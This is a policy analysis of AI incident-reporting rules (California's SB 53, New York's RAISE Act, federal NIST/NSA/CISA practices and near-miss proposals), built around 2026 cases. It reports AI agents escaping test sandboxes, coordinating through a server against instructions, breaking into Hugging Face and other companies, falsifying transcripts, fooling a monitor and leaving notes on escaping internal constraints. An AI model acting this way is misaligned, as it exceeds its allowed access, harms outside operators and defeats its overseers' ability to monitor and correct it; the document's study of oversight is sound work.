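Under the second description, the agents' conduct matches two of the three listed causes, and the attack falls short only because it caused too little harm. An otherwise identical attack would qualify under this description if it destroyed $1.1 billion worth of property, but not if it destroyed $900 million worth and injured nobody.

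It is much less clear whether the fourth description applies. That description requires no injury, and its exception for tests probably does not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. However, the agents mostly aimed their deception at an automated scorer, which marks a model's work and doesn't obviously count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". They escaped mainly by exploiting software flaws, which isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI.

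OpenAI said the attack showed that a real loss of control had become possible, so it is hard to argue that nobody learned anything about catastrophic risk. A cautious company could reasonably have filed a report under the fourth description. The state's reading is more natural, but the wording is unclear enough that two developers could treat the same event differently.

Even if the attack had qualified, the reporting deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after the company connected the attack to its agents and two weeks after it told the public.

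SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which must cover the risks of using models internally. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that neither the disclosure rules nor the enforcement rules covered the attack involving OpenAI. The similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

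### How the definition became so narrow

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, the ability to shut models down completely, and reporting of safety incidents within 72 hours, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations.

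The new bill became narrower as it went through the legislature. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The last change probably refers to interference with model weights and loss of control, the two categories that now require death or injury. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

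After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill instead of the narrower law. The shorter deadline in SB 1047 would not have helped by itself, because no deadline applies to an event that doesn't have to be reported. Wiener's case is stronger on the audits, which could have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to examine its test environments before July.

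A serious argument remains for keeping the law narrow. A narrow law costs companies little to comply with, and each report is likely to deserve attention. An emergency office that rarely receives an AI report can treat every one as urgent. A loosely worded law could bring in so many reports of harmless incidents that the office overlooks the severe ones. Anthropic's search of its own records, for example, found four severe incidents among millions of flagged transcripts.

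Supporters of a narrow law also argue that the state should focus on the worst harms and avoid burdening an industry that pays much of its tax revenue. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* raised the possibility that AI companies would leave California, and quoted an analyst writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress, who complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalise what leading companies already did.

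The concern about false alarms is more persuasive than the one about cost. A report needs only a few lines, so most of the work is deciding which incidents qualify, and a clear threshold can keep that manageable without requiring a death. Requiring actual harm also conflicts with one of SB 53's stated aims, which is for reports to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", because a report filed after a death comes too late to warn of it.

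### Calls to widen California's law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. It said legislators should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes.

The company made two main requests. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal security. It defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

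This definition would cover far more of the incidents of 2026 than the present law does. It would easily include OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Claude Opus 4.7's break-in at a real company, and probably Claude Mythos 5's break-in at a security company. Classifying these incidents would not require estimating a number of deaths or a sum of money. Because the definition uses the word "could", it can also cover failed attempts.

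However, the definition would not cover the visa applications or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic's models used public forms and did not bypass anything. It also would not cover the misuse of OpenAI's own server that its staff noticed in May and June. OpenAI's second request might deal with the underlying weakness, but the government would learn about such events only if the law also required developers to report them.

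OpenAI had an interest in choosing this definition, because it had already disclosed the attack that the definition most closely describes. The proposal is still a substantial improvement for contained incidents, because it replaces a test based on how many people were hurt with one based on what the model did.

*California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) covered an October hearing at which legislators questioned AI executives and experts. The following month, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, addressed how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as an attempt to gather evidence. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and the government checks their claims.

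The Carnegie report defends this approach as a first step but says that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It predicts that unauthorised access by AI models will become more frequent and more damaging. That is a strong reason to widen the definition, because the law's main purpose is to produce evidence, and it fails at that if it leaves out the most informative events of its first year. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and can apply its advice directly in the state's work, and another now works for Anthropic.

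### Where the amendments stand

As of early December 2026, California had not widened the reporting duty. On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would build on SB 53. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed the bill, saying it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been, but added that it had technical faults to fix.

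Other bills go much further. Mowshowitz describes SB 27, introduced by Josh Becker, as a way to slow AI development by limiting the computing power that companies can use for automated AI research. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports more than a dozen AI bills, including proposals to place state evaluators inside large AI companies and to make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. Newsom and governor-elect Xavier Becerra both support new rules.

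Political support is therefore much stronger than in 2025, but SB 53 took almost nine months to pass. At that pace, a bill introduced in December would become law around September 2027. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced that draft.

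SB 53's procedure for updating definitions won't solve this problem because it doesn't require a review of "critical safety incident". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When legislators passed it in 2025, it defined incidents more broadly than it does now. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act New Compliance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, the earlier version covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met that definition.

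Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a weaker version. According to *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026), the original law would have banned the release of unsafe models, while the amended law only requires companies to address the danger in their safety plans. The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the old definition of what must be reported with California's four descriptions. Both states started with broader bills and ended with a reporting duty that mostly depends on harm.

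New York's deadline is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a company to delay its report by delaying its conclusion. At OpenAI, though, different teams knew different parts of what happened in May and June, and the law does not specify how much one person must know before the 72 hours begin.

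| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Reportable incident | Four descriptions, mostly requiring death, injury or catastrophic harm | The same four |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
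| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| First annual summary | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
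| Power to add reporting requirements | No general power in the law | Yes, to promote safety and transparency |

If the RAISE Act had been in force in July, OpenAI would probably still have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. The law also has a geographical limit, so it would have covered the unreleased research model only if OpenAI had developed or operated it at least partly in New York.

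### New York's preparations and its power to make rules

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026). DIGIT opened its online registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, state Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

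The most useful difference from California may be that New York's law lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency in keeping with the law's purpose (last row of the table). The law lists information gathered after a critical safety incident as one example, and its examples are not exhaustive. DIGIT could therefore try to require reports of less severe incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, without waiting for the legislature.

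No proposed rule of this kind appears to be public yet. A developer could challenge one in court, arguing that legislators deliberately chose a narrow definition and that an office should not widen it by regulation. A rule requiring brief, confidential notices of escapes from test environments would probably be easier to defend than one that redefined "critical safety incident".

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the January amendments, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill for a second New York law, the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that it would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, even if they have released no product. These companies would have to report significant increases in a model's risk or in its ability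 to automate research within 72 hours. Independent, state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices.

Companies would have to report a significant increase in risk even if nobody had been harmed. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' unauthorised communication in late May, long before they reached Hugging Face. Much would depend on what counts as "significant", and a company that misunderstood its own evidence, as OpenAI's leaders did in early July, could still fail to report in time. The proposal is only a bill, and the January start date applies to the original law.

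### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act sets lower thresholds than either state's law, at 10 deaths or $100 million. On these figures alone, it would still miss the contained incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and nothing suggests that its cost approached $100 million.

The bill also excludes structured testing. This exclusion would have mattered much more for the incidents of 2026 than the lower thresholds, because the known break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all began in tests. Read literally, the bill would not have covered any of them, no matter how much damage they had done.

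An exclusion for testing makes sense because developers test dangerous behaviour deliberately. If each bad result created a legal problem, they might test less or avoid the hardest tests. People outside the laboratory also don't need an emergency notice when a model breaks into a simulated bank on an isolated machine.

The exclusion is no longer justified once the model reaches a real company's systems, because their owner never agreed to take part and the damage is the same whether the agent was working for a customer or completing an exercise. SB 53 handles this better because its exception covers only deception in a test designed to bring it out. An agent that killed somebody after escaping from a test could still trigger a report. Congress could similarly limit the federal bill's exclusion to what happens inside a test environment, so that any effect on people or systems outside it would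 be covered by the bill.

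## United States federal guidance on incident response and disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires an AI company to report that its model has broken into someone else's system, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The Trump administration began demanding such reports anyway in October 2026, just after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a government website.

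### The White House demand

The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had unveiled a few days earlier. (The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call advanced AI.) Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to move quickly to remedy any harm. Gold (2026) writes in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that companies must report rogue behaviour and "immediately remediate" it. Gold's version would give a company more room to investigate before reporting, because it applies "immediately" to the remedy rather than to disclosure.

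On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, got the job of designing a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

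The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but attached no legal penalty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force also builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding".

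So a company that ignored the demand would probably break no federal law. It would still be taking a risk, because the federal government buys AI systems and can make business harder for a supplier it distrusts. A company that does report has to be truthful, since knowingly making a materially false statement to federal officials is a crime.

Progress since October has mostly concerned other parts of the accord. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor might find an incident that a company had missed or kept quiet about, but this would help outsiders only if the auditor were free to tell them. Michael does not appear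 to have published his reporting process. As late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies decide how, when and what to report.

### What the agencies mean by a control incident

The voluntary practices are the most useful product of that October week. They come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which companies test models.

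*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the measures that keep it under human oversight or its operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task. A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

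Neither definition requires harm. An agent that escapes its sandbox without touching anyone's property has caused a control incident, although under the OECD's definitions the escape would be at most a hazard. Leaving out the harm requirement is a large improvement on the state laws, whose definitions mostly require an injury. The agencies' definition would cover the Hugging Face attack from its first day, and much of what OpenAI's agents did in the weeks before.

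The word "uninstructed" excludes some serious cases. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. So the 2025 espionage campaign, in which hackers directed Claude, is not a control incident. Michael's system should cover such cases, since its scope includes hacks and jailbreaks.

The word "implicit" probably covers the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, because no sensible operator of a simulated exercise wants the model to attack a real company. These cases are harder to classify, though, because Anthropic had told Claude to hack something and the instructions set no limits on where it could look, so one could argue that Claude did as it was told.

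The NSA's announcement (2026) made the definition slightly less clear by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the announcement might leave out an escape that affected only its own network, which the formal definition includes.

### From preparation to review

The agencies wrote the ten practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The first practice covers technical controls, and about half of the incidents described so far could illustrate it. Developers should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and state the scope of the task clearly. They should restrict network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.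 They also need a written policy that sets out a response to each defined scenario, software to enforce the policy automatically, and a way to block or end an agent's activity quickly.

Under the second practice, staff should have clear criteria for recognising incidents and near misses and for scoring their severity, and should rehearse their response. Developers should also give outsiders a way to report problems, and work with independent auditors and evaluators.

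The guidance leaves developers to write the scenarios and choose the severity scores. The agencies accept that some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until they produce a common scale, two companies could follow the guidance in good faith and respond to the same event quite differently.

The agencies ask developers to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors. Validation matters because a monitor can be fooled along with the model, as Anthropic found when it tested one on the Mythos 5 case. Deciding what counts as unexpected is harder. The NSA's examples of trouble include unsanctioned network activity and agents that exploit weaknesses to gain access, but an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do something very similar to an approved target. A useful alarm therefore has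 to depend on the target as well as the technique.

When something goes wrong, the developer should mitigate the undesired activity and shut it down. "Mitigate" leaves room for judgement, because it covers both blocking one server and ending the whole run.

Collecting evidence is numbered just before shutdown, but a developer shouldn't delay shutdown to do it. Hoefer's summary of the guidance includes tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. If logs go continuously to a place that agents cannot alter, stopping a run destroys very little evidence. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, so tampering is already a practical concern.

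The agencies then ask for notice to affected parties, the government and the public. Developers need to plan these notices in advance, as events since the summer show. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

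A developer also can't notify an affected party unless it knows that there is one. The inbound reporting channel is meant to help with this, but Hugging Face could not have used OpenAI's in July because it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". That seems fair with regard to rights, since victims cannot enforce a voluntary practice.

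The developer should verify and strengthen its containment before restarting. OpenAI's restart in July showed that a repair must be tested against the behaviour that caused the incident. The developer still decides when the evidence is good enough, which creates a conflict of interest if delaying a test also delays a product.

The last step is a review, with a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. These could be very valuable to other developers, whose systems may have the same flaw. The agencies have set up channels for companies to share information about incidents and near misses with them, but a company can choose to keep its analysis private.

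### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's decision to let a suspicious run continue is a good test of the guidance, because the responders already understood much of what the agents were doing.

The agencies published their voluntary practices in October, so OpenAI was not bound by them in June. If OpenAI had already adopted them in full, its responders would first have compared what they saw with written criteria. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and had told each one to use only a single specified weakness. The agents broke both limits without instruction when they passed messages through a server and used it to move around the network. This was a control incident, even though nobody outside the company was harmed. Someone who wanted to play it down could have called it a near miss, but the agencies want developers to be able to stop activity quickly in either case.

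OpenAI's control policy would then have set out how to respond. The agencies specifically warn about unauthorised coordination between agents, so a reasonable policy would have covered it. On 27 June the responders apparently had to use their own judgement.

However, following the practices would not necessarily have ended the run. They refer to mechanisms that "block, contain, or terminate" activity, and OpenAI could have met that standard by cutting off the package server while letting the agents continue. That would have helped, but probably not much, since the agents soon got around the repair OpenAI made in July. A policy could also have classed the behaviour as low severity and prescribed closer monitoring.

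The duty to collect evidence might have made more difference. A proper search of the logs on 27 June could have revealed that agents already had administrator control of the server, eight days before OpenAI found out. That finding would very likely have led to a severity score too high for the agents to continue unsupervised. The search might also have exposed the flaw in JFrog's software sooner, and JFrog could then have started on a fix for its other customers.

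The practices would have required OpenAI to make a decision under rules it had written in advance, and well-written rules would probably have led it to stop the run. OpenAI's new procedures are stricter on this point because they make a pause the default after a severe alert.

### What an affected operator has to do

When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the organisation has much the same work to do as after any other intrusion. It usually doesn't know at first that the intruder is an AI system, and most of its legal duties are the same either way.

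1. **Contain the intrusion.** Staff isolate affected machines, revoke credentials and close the route the intruder used. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA has issued guidance on this for government agencies and critical infrastructure. Speed matters more than usual, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.
2. **Save the evidence** before rebuilding anything, and make sure that the tools for reading it will work. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks in a readiness check whether a company could switch to an AI model under its own control if its usual provider refused to process the attack files. Hugging Face had to do exactly this.
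3. **Find the developer.** If traces point to an AI company, the operator should ask it to confirm that the agents have stopped, to preserve its transcripts, and to list every credential and file the agents obtained. SANS suggests settling in advance whom to call if a vendor's internal test gets into the company's systems.
4. **Notify whoever is owed notice**, which may include regulators, customers, insurers and the police.
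5. **Restore service and check for tampering.** SANS distinguishes between proving that software is intact and merely having found no sign of changes. A company that distributes software to others needs the first.
6. **Review the response** and rehearse it again. One of SANS's questions is whether the company has practised handling two severe incidents in the same week, which seemed a far-fetched exercise until recently.

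Several American laws can apply at the fourth step. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These rules do not cover many of the 2026 cases, because most of the reported attacks by escaped agents exposed no personal data and many of the victims are private companies.

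The law with the widest reach would be the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties take effect only when CISA issues a final rule setting out which organisations and incidents are covered. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. On 28 September 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *US* that the law was expected to move forward soon but that key details were still uncertain. The reporting duties were not yet in effect at that point.

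If the duty had been in force in July, Hugging Face might have had to report the intrusion, depending on whether the final rule covered a company of its size and type. The intrusion would probably have qualified, since agents gained administrator-level access to production systems. Counting from 13 July, when staff cut off the agents, the deadline would have been 16 July. Hugging Face published its disclosure that day and had already decided to involve law enforcement, so the law would have had little effect on its timing.

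CIRCIA would also have given the government only part of the information it needed. As the three agencies explain, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. CIRCIA requires the target's operator to report. Hugging Face could have described the stolen credentials but not the model, the developer or the test. OpenAI could have supplied those three details once it made the connection, but CIRCIA would not have required it to report another company's breach. The authorities need both reports and some way of matching them. NIST seems aware of the gap. In November it published the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the work still to do, along with an update to NIST's general guide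 on responding to cyber incidents.

### Whether a voluntary process is enough

The best argument for a voluntary process is speed. The agencies published their practices a week after Anthropic's disclosure, while a binding rule can take much longer, as it has under CIRCIA. Voluntary guidance is also easier to revise, which matters because the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details. And a company can share a suspicion it only half understands without first asking its lawyers whether the event meets a legal definition.

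Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies may therefore say more if they don't expect punishment, but a voluntary report isn't automatically protected. CIRCIA limits the use of its reports in lawsuits and enforcement and exempts them from public records requests, but a task force cannot create protection from private lawsuits by announcing it. Warning companies that failures "will not be tolerated" without explaining the consequences doesn't build trust either. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* claims that the task force has since urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report. Emergent is a software vendor and its page is undated, so the claim needs better support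 before a company relies on it.

Secrecy has a stronger justification, because the government can privately warn the maker of flawed software, while a public report would also alert attackers. This supports keeping reports confidential, but confidential reporting can still be mandatory, as it is in California.

The main argument against a voluntary process is that a company can choose not to report an embarrassing incident. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Fischer and Presta. A voluntary system also misrepresents the industry, because the companies that report most will look the most dangerous. Without a public record, outsiders can't correct for this or find out whether officials acted on what they learned.

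Delay is a problem even when a company does report. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic over the false homicide tip, which its model sent in July. The company detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October. A promise to disclose "immediately" would not have shortened the two months before anyone noticed, but a legal deadline could have shortened the time between detection and disclosure.

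NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, similarly wants policymakers to tie each cyber reporting rule to a public purpose. A voluntary process works well for exchanging lessons, where candour matters more than completeness, and CISA already has a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI-related security information. Such a process is poorly suited to protecting victims, because a company whose systems an agent has entered needs to know even if the developer would rather not disclose it.

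Only Congress can create a general federal duty of that kind. Leiserson (2026) called for "Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions" in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees on AI-enabled cyber incidents. For now, the White House is relying on the companies' cooperation.

### The channel between the United States and China

Some incidents will cross national borders, beyond the reach of domestic processes. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Little about the channel seems to be public, not even what would trigger a message or who would receive it. Neither government appears to have said that it has used the channel.

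The channel would probably be most valuable for preventing misunderstandings. Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese cloud company. The company's staff would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion coming from American machines, and for a week nobody could have told them it was a test gone wrong. They might reasonably have concluded that the American government was behind it. A message sent promptly through the channel could correct that impression, if the Chinese side believed the message. The channel would be much less useful for deliberate attacks like the 2025 espionage campaign, since a government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to admit it.

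Even when an attack is accidental, the US government can pass on only what it knows, which depends on the developer tracing the attack to its own agents and choosing to report it.

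## Proposals for near-miss reporting and independent investigation

People outside the AI companies learned of the 2026 break-ins because a developer chose to disclose them, a victim noticed an intruder, or government testers and independent researchers published their findings, and reporting laws played almost no part. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's 18 September 2026 brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI, treats this as evidence of gaps in the state and EU rules and recommends seven changes.

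| Recommendation | A failure of 2026 that it would address |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The EU's research exemption may exclude tests of unreleased models |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what outside investigators could examine |
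| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Anthropic found one break-in about seven months late, when ordinary logs may have expired |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Google disclosed its models' break-ins only after a newspaper asked |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's agents got around its July repair within two days |

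Extending the reporting duty to near misses and tests matters most, because regulators and investigators can do little about an event that nobody has to report.

### Near misses and NASA's confidential reports

Current California law usually doesn't require a company to tell the state when it finds its agents on the internet without permission, unless somebody gets hurt. A duty to report near misses could have required OpenAI to report in late May, when one of its teams saw agents online without permission. Legislators would need to define a near miss, and they could borrow the definition of a control near-miss from the federal agencies' voluntary guidance.

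Near misses often have the same causes as accidents, and there are more of them to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites hospital studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused a serious injury and 82% caused none. The paper also gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events, but the hospital figures imply a ratio of less than five to one. Hospitals probably differ in what they count as a near miss, so neither figure is much use for predicting how many reports AI developers would file.

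American aviation learned the value of sharing near-miss reports after a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a reliable way to warn TWA's.

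The FAA started a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began receiving the reports instead. This arrangement, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of what went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Analysts read each report, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and warn the FAA or the industry if they see a hazard. TinyFish, a software vendor whose newsletter compares ASRS with proposals for AI, stresses that NASA removes identifying information before anyone else sees the report and sends the reporter proof of filing. If the FAA later finds that a pilot with this proof broke a rule, it waives the penalty as long as the pilot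 filed within ten days, the violation was accidental, the event involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years.

AI lacks several of the conditions that make near-miss reporting work in aviation. A pilot's report is one among 100,000, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so removing a company's name from a report does little to conceal which company it came from. Pilots usually know when they have had a close call, while a developer may not find out for months. No AI body has both NASA's technical competence and its lack of enforcement powers, although NIST comes fairly close.

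ASRS may therefore be a better model for individual employees than for companies. CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. A confidential channel open to staff at developers, testing firms and cloud providers would have thousands of potential users, which makes anonymity more realistic. If one of the responders on 27 June had disagreed with the advice to let OpenAI's test continue, they could have used the channel to report it. The channel could run alongside the company reports that GovAI recommends and would provide a check on them.

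### How many reports are too many

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts that near misses can matter for safety but argues that voluntary information-sharing suits them better than formal reporting, because it is concerned about the volume of reports. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by models. If an emergency office received each of these as a separate urgent notice, its staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

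Reading 30,000 short reports would be manageable. At 15 minutes each, it would take 7,500 hours, or about a year's work for five people. Most of the events would not need separate reports. A law could require prompt notice when an agent reaches an outsider's system or defeats a safeguard, and a quarterly count by type of everything less serious. These counts would reveal a sudden rise in one category without anyone having to read thousands of forms.

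A worse problem with a purely voluntary channel is that people don't use it. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. In most of the missed cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report. In cybersecurity, the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware group's network and found that only about 20% of the victims had gone to law enforcement. Both figures concern actual harm, and people are presumably even less likely to report a near miss.

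The hospital finding suggests that the definition of a reportable event matters as much as the duty to report. An engineer can apply a list of specific events, such as "an agent reached the internet when it should have been offline", more easily than a phrase like "materially higher catastrophic risk".

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing voluntary agreement among leading developers to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. An agent that escapes a test fits only loosely into those categories, and the institute found that details of how companies use the agreement were unclear. Despite the agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered separately that their agents could get out of tests.

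Voluntary and mandatory reporting can coexist. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studies nine safety-critical industries, considers a role for each. A workable split would make reporting mandatory for escapes and serious control failures, and voluntary for anomalies that are only partly understood.

### Tests and internal use

GovAI's second recommendation departs from an assumption that seemed natural until recently, that mandatory reporting should cover only incidents after a developer has deployed its system. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed such a rule, which would have missed all the break-ins that began in tests.

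It would also miss problems that stay inside the company. CNAS cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes in the company's infrastructure, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Such notes don't injure anyone, but a regulator would want to know about them before the company gave its next model more access.

A reporting duty that covers testing could still exempt bad behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The duty would apply when an agent crosses a boundary the developer intended to enforce, for example by taking control of the server meant to isolate it.

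### METR's root-cause investigations

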